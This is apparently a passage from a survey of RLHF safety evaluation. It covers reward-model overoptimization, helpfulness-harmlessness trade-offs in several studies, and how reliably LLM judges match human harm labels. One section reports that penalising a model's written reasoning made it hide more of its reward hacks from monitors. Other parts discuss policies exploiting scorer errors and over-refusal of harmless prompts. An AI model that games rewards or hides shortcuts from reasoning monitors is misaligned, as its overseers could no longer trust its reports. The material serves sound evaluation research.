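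Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that the correlation between rewards strongly affects where the peaks lie. They tested only one pair of rewards, so they couldn't show how the peaks move as the correlation changes. Both rewards were also meant to capture a single idea of quality, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflict. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the peaks interact than of where they would lie for a safety-trained chatbot.

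Safe RLHF limits only the cost, so its objective doesn't stop the policy from raising its helpfulness score past the point where behaviour stops improving. The targets used by Moskovitz and colleagues do stop this, but finding them takes repeated measurements with the better reference. A developer who can make those measurements could also use them in the plot instead of reward-model scores.

### What penalties, retraining and ensembles fixed

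Gao and colleagues found that the standard precaution, a penalty on KL divergence, worked like stopping training early. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but the penalised policy had a higher proxy score. A plot of proxy scores would therefore make the penalised policy look better even though its gold score was no higher. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

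Another precaution is to collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model, as Dai and colleagues did in each round of Safe RLHF. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Each extra round therefore adds less than the one before, and going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in later work on repeated RLHF, retraining slowed overoptimization but the gains shrank with each round. It also reports that methods which train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, get worse in a similar way at high KL divergence.

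Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways. If the five models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 and another response 3.5 each, the first response wins on the mean, by 4 to 3.5, because one model scores it too high. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so the second response wins by 3.5 to 3. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the second response wins by 3.5 to 2.

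The researchers tested these methods with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, neither the worst-case nor the uncertainty-weighted score led to any overoptimisation. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation on the noisy labels.

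Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious scores reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. This combination didn't notably lower quality. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality a lot.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance between the models rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on their average score, but to only about 1.2 times when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. This fits the idea that the policy had been exploiting the errors of individual models.

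However, disagreement between models can only expose errors they don't share. If the crowdworkers preferred confident answers to correct ones, all five models would learn that preference and their scores would agree. The experiment couldn't test this, because the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, and the flipped labels were random. Ensembles therefore seem good at reducing errors that arise by chance in training, but poor at correcting for biased data. Biased data may matter more for safety plots, since so many reward models are trained on the same few datasets.

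### Which errors do damage

Errors in a reward model differ in how much they affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which ones matter for a simplified policy with one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. Each response has a number, its logit, that determines its probability. In the simplest case, training changes each logit at the rate

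probability of the response × (its score − the policy's mean score)

A response that scores below the mean therefore becomes less likely. If a reward model gives a poor response −0.5 when it deserves −0.9, and both scores are below the mean, the error makes almost no difference. An error in scoring a very rare response also has little effect, at least for a while, because the response's probability in the formula is close to zero.

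Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose the mean score is 0.2. A mediocre response has a probability of 30% and a score of 0.4, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.06. The best response has a score of 1 but a probability of only 1%, so its logit rises at 0.008. The policy moves towards the mediocre response, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay stuck near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response below the mean would keep the policy away from it. A bland refusal of a borderline request might be such a response, since it is likely and passable but not the best answer. By the same logic, overrating a bad response can slow training even if its score never comes close to the highest.

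The result about rare responses holds only for a given length of training. The starting probability it permits for such a response shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that has no effect in a short run may matter in a long one. The result therefore need not contradict the best-of-n example, in which a rare response did the damage.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much harm each error would do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a policy trains against the scorer. The effect of an error also depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm. If two methods on the same plot start from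 different policies, the same scorer may overrate one more than the other.

### When the penalty falls on the evidence

In a small, non-production training run at Google, developers accidentally let a penalty for reward hacking apply to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking here means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to take a shortcut often mentions it there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

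During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone tracking only those words. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because those features are an indirect sign of hacking. In a comparable run after developers had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but the rise in hacking may have had other causes.

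## Do people and training models draw the same frontier for safety-trained models?

The controlled experiments on overoptimization mostly used automatic scores in place of human judgment. Testing whether real safety-trained policies show the same gap requires scores from both learned models and people for the same policies, and few papers publish both. In those that do, the two sets of scores mostly agree on harm and differ mainly on helpfulness.

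### Safe RLHF improves on both axes, by different amounts

Dai and colleagues drew four scatter plots, one for the starting model (Alpaca-7B) and one for the model after each of three rounds of training. Each point is one response, plotted by the cost and reward that the unified models assign it. Alpaca-7B's responses fall almost evenly on either side of zero cost. The first round shifts responses towards lower cost, and the second leaves fewer on the harmful side. The third shifts them towards higher reward while most stay safe.

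Human labels show the same trend. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, close to the cost model's even split, but only 2.45% of the third-round policy's responses. Elo scores based on judgments by GPT-4 and by people also rose on both axes, though by different amounts.

Random error by GPT-4 wouldn't explain these differences. A judge that sometimes picks at random pulls every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks every Elo gain. But GPT-4's judgments showed a smaller gain than people's on helpfulness and a slightly larger one on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap may be chance, since the gains correspond to win rates of about 82% for GPT-4 and 80% for people, but the helpfulness gap is harder to attribute to chance.

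The unified models are not an independent check on the training scorers, even though they were never used as the reward in training. They helped to choose the checkpoints, and they were trained on the same comparisons as the training scorers, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter network and using the same losses. If the crowdworkers had a consistent bias, both sets of models probably learned it.

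The crowdworkers made their comparisons before the third-round policy existed, because each round collects its data before training. The unified models therefore had to extrapolate to that policy's responses. The human labels suggest that the models got the direction right. But those labels also came from the project's crowdworkers, so the agreement mainly shows that the models predict that workforce's judgments well.

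Human judgments support the paper's claim of improvement more than its claim about the frontier. To compare Safe RLHF with a fixed trade-off, Dai and colleagues trained policies on reward minus a constant multiple of cost, using seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Safe RLHF lay outside the curve formed by these policies' win rates, all of which came from GPT-4, as did Safe RLHF's. People confirmed that Safe RLHF moves a policy up and to the right of its starting point, but they did not judge whether it moves the policy further than a fixed trade-off does.

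### SafeDPO and a reversal on helpfulness

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored eight policies with the unified models and GPT-4, and had people score three of them. Their own method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model. DPO makes the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under the starting policy.

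SafeDPO takes pairs ranked for helpfulness and edits them using the safety labels. If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the rejected response is safe, the two swap places. If neither is safe, the method discards the pair. Let m be the rise in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the rejected one's. With the settings in the main experiments, the loss is

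loss = −ln σ(0.1 × m − Δ)

where Δ is 10 when a safe response faces an unsafe one and 0 when both are safe. The margin makes the method push hard against unsafe responses. A safe–unsafe pair pulls on the policy at nearly full strength until m approaches 100, while a safe–safe pair starts at half strength and weakens from there.

The other policies include a supervised baseline, Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on example responses from the Safe RLHF data. Three more were trained with ordinary DPO on different selections of preference pairs. Kim and colleagues trained the Safe RLHF policy with the official code and took SACPO and its variant P-SACPO from published checkpoints. The automatic scores are based on each policy's answers to 798 test questions. The reward model's scores below use a scale where the supervised baseline is 0 and DPO on helpfulness is 10. GPT-4 graded helpfulness out of 10.

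| Policy | Helpfulness, reward model | Safe, cost model | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Safe, GPT-4 | Helpful, people | Safe, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 0.00 | 45.5% | 4.25 | 53.0% | 86.8% | 43.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.00 | 37.6% | 4.32 | 43.4% | – | – |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.52 | 75.7% | 6.69 | 83.8% | – | – |
| DPO, safe response preferred | 9.08 | 49.8% | 5.43 | 58.7% | – | – |
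| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 7.68 | 96.6% | 49.7% | 93.2% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.6% | 7.59 | 96.1% | – | – |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.5% | 7.69 | 94.1% | – | – |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 8.14 | 100.0% | 49.9% | 94.3% |

The safety results agree well. The cost model and GPT-4 rank the eight policies in the same order, except that they swap Safe RLHF and SACPO, which are less than a percentage point apart. People rank the three policies they judged in that order too, and their safety figures are within 5 points of the cost model's. This agreement is hard to reconcile with Pandit and colleagues' finding that the Safe RLHF cost model rejects most safe responses, and it makes it seem more likely that their test put the cut-off in the wrong place.

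People reversed the automatic ranking on helpfulness. The unified models and GPT-4 both rate SafeDPO the safest and most helpful of the three policies that people also rated, so it is the only point on the frontier and safety appears to require no loss of helpfulness. People rated the supervised baseline by far the most helpful and by far the least safe, so it joins SafeDPO on the frontier and a developer has to choose between them. The human scores for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF are too close to distinguish with 100 questions.

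### Two definitions of helpfulness

For the human study, Kim and colleagues took the last 100 questions of the test set and generated two responses per question from each of the three policies. Five screened annotators, recruited through Prolific at £9 an hour, labelled the responses for safety and helpfulness. The researchers told them that helpfulness does not cover morality or personal safety.

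In the paper's example, a user wants to take out frustration on a pet and asks how to abuse it without anyone noticing. One answer describes ways to do it, and the other suggests healthier ways to handle the frustration. The researchers told annotators to label the first answer helpful but harmful and the second harmless but not helpful. They report that answers like the second often count as both safe and helpful in the Safe RLHF data. A policy that declines harmful requests therefore loses helpfulness under the annotators' instructions but may gain it under the dataset's labels.

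Dai and colleagues describe their labels differently, since the compliant answer in their serial-killer example should rank higher on helpfulness. But their human results fit the account by Kim and colleagues better. Dai's crowdworkers strongly preferred the third-round Safe RLHF policy to Alpaca-7B for helpfulness. Kim's annotators called 86.8% of the supervised baseline's responses helpful and only 49.7% of Safe RLHF's. The policies and questions weren't identical, and Dai's study used comparisons while Kim's used yes-or-no labels. Even so, the two groups of people reached opposite conclusions about how the same training method affects helpfulness, so a model that perfectly imitated one group would badly mispredict the other.

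The labels from Kim's annotators can support either ranking, depending on whether an unsafe response can count as helpful. If it can't, SafeDPO ranks ahead of the baseline. Only 43.0% of the baseline's responses were safe, so at most 43.0% were both safe and helpful. For SafeDPO, 94.3% were safe and 49.9% were helpful, so at least 44.2% were both. SafeDPO's true lead is probably larger, since these figures assume the worst case for it.

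GPT-4 seems to grade helpfulness in roughly this combined sense. Its helpfulness and safety rankings of the eight policies have a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between GPT-4's and the reward model's helpfulness rankings is only 0.12. Eight policies are too few for precise estimates, but GPT-4's measures of helpfulness and safety clearly overlap a great deal.

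Individual grades also show GPT-4's preference for safe answers. When a user asked for the best scams to take people's money, GPT-4 scored a detailed list of scams 1, 2 and 1 out of 10 for helpfulness under three differently worded grading prompts. It scored a refusal that suggested legal ways to earn money 8, 9 and 10. Wording mattered more for a milder request, where advice on insulting a "frenemy" without being noticed scored 4, 7 and 2. SafeDPO beat the supervised baseline on helpfulness in 84% to 92% of direct comparisons under all three prompts, so rewording didn't remove the preference for safe answers.

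The reward model may give the supervised baseline a low score because of the detail or style of its answers, which training on preference pairs would improve. Harmfulness does not explain the low score, since DPO on helpfulness is even less safe and scores highest of all. Human annotators only had to say whether a response was helpful, so a thin answer could count as much as an excellent one. The change from yes-or-no judgments to scores may therefore account for part of the reversal under the reward model, alongside the change of definition.

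Overoptimization is an unlikely cause. SafeDPO had no reward or cost model to exploit during training, yet people found it almost exactly as helpful as Safe RLHF, which trained against both. The two policies also fell below the supervised baseline by the same amount. Both tend to decline harmful requests, which counted against them under the annotators' instructions.

In a later comparison, Kim and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO won 84.5% of helpfulness comparisons against DPO trained for helpfulness. When they kept only the pairs in which both responses were safe, the figure fell to 62.1%, so much of the lead seems to have come from safety. The remaining pairs probably came from easier questions, since the DPO model had to answer them safely too. The 62.1% may therefore not hold for the full set.

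### When near-copies of the training scorers do the scoring

The same paper contains a much clearer case of overoptimization. Kim and colleagues rescored six of the policies with an earlier pair of public reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. They say this reward model had almost the same training data, architecture and settings as the one they used to train their Safe RLHF policy, and that the two cost models were also closely similar.

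These near-copies score Safe RLHF as far more helpful than every other policy. On the scale of the table above, where the supervised baseline is 0 and DPO on helpfulness is 10, Safe RLHF gets 21.0 and SafeDPO gets 2.5. Under the unified reward model, they get 4.2 and 4.6, and people found them equally helpful. Since both policies decline many harmful requests, different definitions of helpfulness are unlikely to explain such a large lead, and most of it looks like an illusory gain.

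The harm axis moved less, and the size of the change depends on whether harm is measured by mean score or by harmless ratio. With the near-copy, Safe RLHF had a better mean harmlessness score than SafeDPO, 11.8 against 7.7. With the unified cost model, SafeDPO scored better, 6.0 against 3.6. SafeDPO had the higher harmless ratio with both cost models, 96% against 91% with the near-copy and 97% against 89% with the unified model. Safe RLHF had probably learned to push already safe responses to very low cost scores.

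Kim and colleagues call the unified models independent evaluators, but that is somewhat overstated because the models learned from the same project's data. They differed enough from the training scorers to remove the inflated lead, but an error common to the whole dataset could still affect both. The Safe RLHF result also varies between training runs. Across three random seeds, its mean helpfulness on the unified scale was 3.25 (standard error 0.54), compared with 4.38 (standard error 0.11) for SafeDPO. The single run in the main table was fairly good for Safe RLHF, so small differences between these two policies don't mean much.

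### Llama 2 under Meta's scorers, GPT-4 and people

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a chatbot in five successive versions, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. To save money, the team first compared candidate models by their scores under the latest reward models, and later had people evaluate the major versions as a check.

*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* plots successive versions of Llama 2-Chat by their win rates against OpenAI's ChatGPT, with one axis for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In the first of two plots, Meta's own reward models pick the winners, and Llama 2-Chat passes 50% on both axes after the third version. In the second, GPT-4 picks them, with the order of the two answers randomised. Meta's researchers warn that their reward models may favour their own model, and they expect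 GPT-4 to be more neutral. GPT-4 gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller lead, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

Human raters reduced the lead further. They compared the largest Llama 2-Chat model (70 billion parameters) with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on helpfulness, using about 4,000 prompts and three raters per prompt. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives it about 52%. Touvron and colleagues put the 95% confidence intervals for this evaluation at between 1% and 2%, so the two models were roughly level. The prompts differed from the 584 helpfulness prompts behind the automatic plots, and GPT-4 may have handled ties differently, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

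Touvron and colleagues also compared their reward models' scores with grades from three annotators, who rated responses on a seven-point scale. The scores were well calibrated overall against these grades. The team also tracked a more general reward model, trained on a range of public datasets, to detect divergence from human preferences. They saw none and suggest that regularly updating the reward models may have prevented it.

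This was a sensible but limited precaution. Meta had also mixed public preference data into the training of its own reward models, partly to prevent reward hacking, so the general model could share some of their errors. If they all overvalued long answers, for example, their scores would rise together and the test would not reveal the error.

One of the paper's conclusions about the trade-off also relies on the reward models used in training. The team used the two reward models to score two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, only one of which had seen adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning. That version scored higher on safety and about the same on helpfulness, so the team concluded that more safety training does not noticeably reduce helpfulness when there is enough helpfulness data.

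However, they measured safety on one set of prompts and helpfulness on another. During training, the policy's reward on prompts tagged as risky came from the safety model alone, so helpfulness on those prompts wasn't rewarded. If the policy became evasive on them, a helpfulness score from separate prompts might not show it. The human comparison with ChatGPT can't settle the question either, because it didn't compare the two intermediate versions.

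### A more recent plot without human ratings

Some newer papers still draw the main plot with the training scorers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) introduce HC-RLHF, which modifies Safe RLHF to give a statistical guarantee of safety. HC-RLHF trains the policy under a stricter cost limit to allow for sampling error. It then tests the policy on separate prompts and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on the policy's mean cost is at or below zero. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned an unsafe policy.

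"Unsafe" here means an average cost above zero under the cost model used to train the policy. The researchers fitted that model only to harm rankings, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used, so nothing in the data ties a cost of zero to what people consider safe. The guarantee can be valid for the model's average cost and still be weak evidence of how many responses a person would find harmful.

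Chittepu and colleagues used the same reward and cost models to train the policies and to plot them. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, when HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher 70% of the time. GPT-4 also compared the two policies on 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 55% and lost 30% on helpfulness, and won 46% and lost 29% on harmlessness. These results agree with the plot in direction, although the harmlessness result is borderline with so few prompts. Chittepu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a reasonable proxy for people and report no human ratings.

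### How the gaps differ

The table below sets the cases side by side. Each row compares the first policy with the second.

| Study | Policies compared | First policy's training scorer | Result from learned scorers | Result from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Safe RLHF, third round, and Alpaca-7B | Reward and cost models, retrained each round | Unified models: better on both axes. GPT-4: +245 Elo for helpfulness, +268 for harmlessness | +364 for helpfulness, +238 for harmlessness |
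| Kim and colleagues | SafeDPO and supervised baseline | None | Unified models and GPT-4: more helpful and safer | Safer but much less helpful |
| Kim and colleagues | Safe RLHF and SafeDPO | Reward and cost models | Near-copies: far more helpful. Unified models: slightly less helpful | No clear difference |
| Touvron and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT | Meta's two reward models | Meta's models: clear lead. GPT-4: smaller lead, above 60% | Roughly level on helpfulness |
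| Chittepu and colleagues | HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF | Reward and cost models | Training scorers and GPT-4: better on both axes | None |

When learned scorers and people agree on the order of policies but not on the size of the differences, as they did for Dai and colleagues, the claim that one policy dominates another still holds, but estimates of how much helpfulness is gained per point of harmlessness depend on the judge. That ratio was about 0.9 Elo points by GPT-4's judgments and about 1.5 by people's. A lead can also shrink until it is barely a lead, as Llama 2-Chat's did.

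A change in the order of policies on one axis is more serious, because it can add policies to the frontier or remove them from it. Safe RLHF's large lead in helpfulness disappeared when Kim and colleagues replaced the near-copies with the unified models. Both reward models were meant to predict the same kind of human choice, so the error came from how closely one of them matched the training scorer. A more independent scorer can fix this kind of error.

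No scorer can correct for a change in what the helpfulness axis measures. A developer first has to decide whether explaining how to abuse a pet counts as helpful, then give annotators and automatic judges the same definition. Measuring helpfulness only on harmless requests avoids much of this problem, because a good answer to such a request is helpful under either definition.

Kim and colleagues did something close to this with XSTest, the test of exaggerated caution, which also includes unsafe prompts. They used GPT-5.1 to measure how often seven of the policies refused harmless prompts and how often they responded safely to unsafe ones. SafeDPO responded safely to every unsafe prompt, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF, but it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2%. Five of the seven policies are on the frontier by these two measures, whereas only SafeDPO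 was on it by GPT-4's helpfulness and safety scores.

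## How closely do automatic judges agree with people about harm?

In the SafeDPO study, the share of responses the cost model classified as safe was within 5 percentage points of the human figure for each policy that people rated. Shares can be this close even when a scorer's labels for individual responses differ from people's, because missed harms and false alarms partly cancel out. These errors may cancel out to a different degree for another policy, so the scorer's accuracy on individual responses also matters.

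### Why 96% agreement can hide most of the harm

Suppose people read 1,000 responses and call 50 of them harmful. An automatic judge flags 30 responses, including 20 of those 50, so it raises 10 false alarms and misses 30 harmful responses. The judge and the people agree on the other 960, which gives a raw agreement of 96%, compared with 95% for a judge that never flags anything.

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 20 out of 30, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance. In this example, people label 5% of responses harmful and the judge labels 3%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "harmful" for 0.15% of responses and "harmless" for 92.15%, so they would agree 92.3% of the time.

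kappa = (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The judge that never flags anything gets 0.

Most of these measures also depend on how common harmful responses are. In the table below, the judge's flag rates stay fixed at 40% of harmful responses and about 1% of harmless ones, and only the share of responses that are harmful changes.

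| Harmful per 1,000, people | Flagged by the judge | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 205 | 69% | 97% | 40% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 30 | 96% | 67% | 40% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 14 | 98% | 28% | 40% | 0.32 |

Successful safety training moves a policy down this table. Raw agreement rises even though the judge hasn't improved, and most of its flags become false alarms. The judge underestimates harm in the first two rows and overestimates it in the third. Evaluators can correct for this with a small set of human labels, but not with a raw agreement figure alone.

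The same problem shows up when researchers compare judges with each other. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six LLM judges assessed 300 English responses that offered advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people. The judges agreed on safety 73.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that can handle more than two raters, was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, had also written the responses, and it gave every one of them the same safety label in all six languages tested.

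### Judges on responses that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges do little better than chance on responses to jailbreaks. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and using four kinds of jailbreak. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz rated the rest. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and found 95% agreement on whether responses were harmful.

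Four judges designed for safety evaluation scored the same responses. For the main comparison, the researchers used a sample of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses. On plain requests, the HarmBench project's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

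A badly placed cut-off can make a good scorer look poor, as may have happened when Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model. To check for this, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on any cut-off. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the judge JailJudge on responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the five ways of eliciting responses, so moving the cut-off would hardly have helped.

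Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. For several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. When the other three judges were all wrong about a response, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. It would have stayed near 54% if the judges' errors were independent, so the judges seem to share many weaknesses.

These errors also changed which jailbreak looked strongest. Evaluators usually count a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting responses, so a method that produces many responses is more likely to trigger a false alarm. Similarly, a reward model is more likely to overrate at least one response in a large best-of-n sample. To correct for the judge's errors, the researchers multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision. In their main example, the method with the highest reported rate had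 the lowest corrected rate.

The claim about coin flips holds only for a narrow set of responses. To save effort, the researchers first ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, and people labelled only the responses it flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response that remained, and similar judges may well make the same mistake.

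A judge can do well on ordinary responses and still be close to chance on a sample like this. Suppose a judge classifies all of 9,000 plain refusals correctly but only 55% of 1,000 difficult cases. Its overall accuracy is then 95.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures something close to the accuracy on difficult cases, so it doesn't show that judges misclassify about half of all responses.

The result is still relevant to the harm axis, because a policy's measured harm rate is the share of its responses that the judge flags. People called 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision was only about 22% on this sample. The paper prints 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but these percentages appear to be swapped. It also reports that ratings become less common from 1 to 5, in which case the top three ratings can't make up more than 60% of the total.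 Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of harm. The labellers rated whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful, as did partial help with heavy caveats. A judge that checks for usable dangerous information would reasonably disagree with the labellers in both cases. The researchers didn't test models trained specifically to resist jailbreaks, and they suspect those models' responses would be even harder to judge.

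As a remedy, the researchers propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This would make comparisons less noisy, but it would leave out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at detecting, so a policy could get worse on those without its score falling.

### Where agreement is high

Other recent studies found much closer agreement. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested AI assistants for smart glasses, which receive video from the wearer's point of view along with a spoken or written request. GPT-4.1 judged the responses. Three people checked its verdicts on 225 responses from five models, and it agreed with them about which were unsafe 93.8% of the time.

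Unsafe responses were common in this study, making up about 16% to 87% of each model's responses on the full benchmark. If people and the judge had each called 65% of the checked responses unsafe, 93.8% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86. If they had each called 5% unsafe, the same agreement would give a kappa of only 0.35.

The criterion was also fairly easy to apply, because the judge mostly had to detect a refusal or warning. A response counted as safe if it refused or pointed out the danger, and as unsafe if it answered without a warning. Agreement was lower, though still above 80%, when the judge had to assess whether a model had understood the harm, including who would suffer it and how.

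Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, compared an automatic harm judge with human raters. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 small models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. One language model supplied the training reward, and a separate held-out model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged harm. The three researchers rated 150 responses from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores. They then left out each person in turn and measured how well that person, or the judge, matched the average of the other two. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.807 for the people and 0.786 for the judge.

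The judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did but often gave lower harm scores. For advice about risky behaviour, its mean score was 2.5, compared with 3.3 from people. In therapy conversations, the means were 1.7 and 2.1, and for political answers they were nearly equal. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use the judge to track changes in harm and don't interpret its absolute scores. As with the cost model, a constant error would distort harmless ratios but not comparisons of mean scores. With a cut-off of 3, for example, an advice response with average scores would count as harmful according to people but safe according to the judge.

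This judge's agreement with human ratings was probably also helped by the researchers selecting responses with a wide range of harm scores. It's easier to rank an enthusiastic endorsement of smoking against a careful warning than to rank two careful answers. The researchers had also designed the criterion and used the same definitions as the judge, so misunderstandings were less likely than with outside raters.

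Agreement among judges also varies widely with the kind of harm. For responses to requests about violence, crime and similar topics, the six judges tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues had an alpha in English of 0.60 for safety and 0.90 for whether the response was a refusal. For regulated advice, alpha for safety was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of those responses unsafe on the grounds that such advice was inappropriate for a language model to give. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, but judges that disagree this much can't all match people closely.

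Automatic judges seem to agree with people less often when choosing the safer of two responses. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges on 2,303 pairs of responses, each compared by three people. The judges matched the human majority 62% to 71% of the time, and all of them fell below 60% on self-harm. Some of this disagreement may be due to the difficulty of the task, since the Safe RLHF crowdworkers often disagreed about harm too.

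### Rewording the rules and the responses

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded an LLM judge's rules for what counts as unsafe and measured how many verdicts changed. The judges read records of AI agents' actions rather than chat responses. The researchers changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that each new version kept the original meaning. Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the input stays the same, so the researchers measured how often this happened in repeated runs and subtracted that rate.

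Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond that baseline. In one case, the judge rated an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request as unsafe in every run with the original rules, but as safe after the exceptions were moved, although none of the exceptions applied. The abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect, but the detailed results include a larger one, 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes to sentence structure. Rewording changed no verdicts beyond the baseline for GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model.

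When Weng and colleagues made the judges' rules more lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. This was several times the effect of any rewording, so the judges do mostly follow the content of the rules. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. They are also a reason not to compare harmless ratios from papers that gave their judges different rules, since the effect of the rules could be larger than that of the training methods.

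Within a single plot, every policy usually faces the same rules, and the wording of the responses matters more. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond in front of each response, leaving the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. They then asked judges to compare the new version with the original. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic version safer. That version's wins minus its losses came to 97% of comparisons in the detailed results and 98% in the abstract.

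That number comes from one judge comparing texts that differed only in the apology. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's responses. This raised the first model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With Command R Plus it made almost no difference, and with Command R it lowered the win rate by 8 points.

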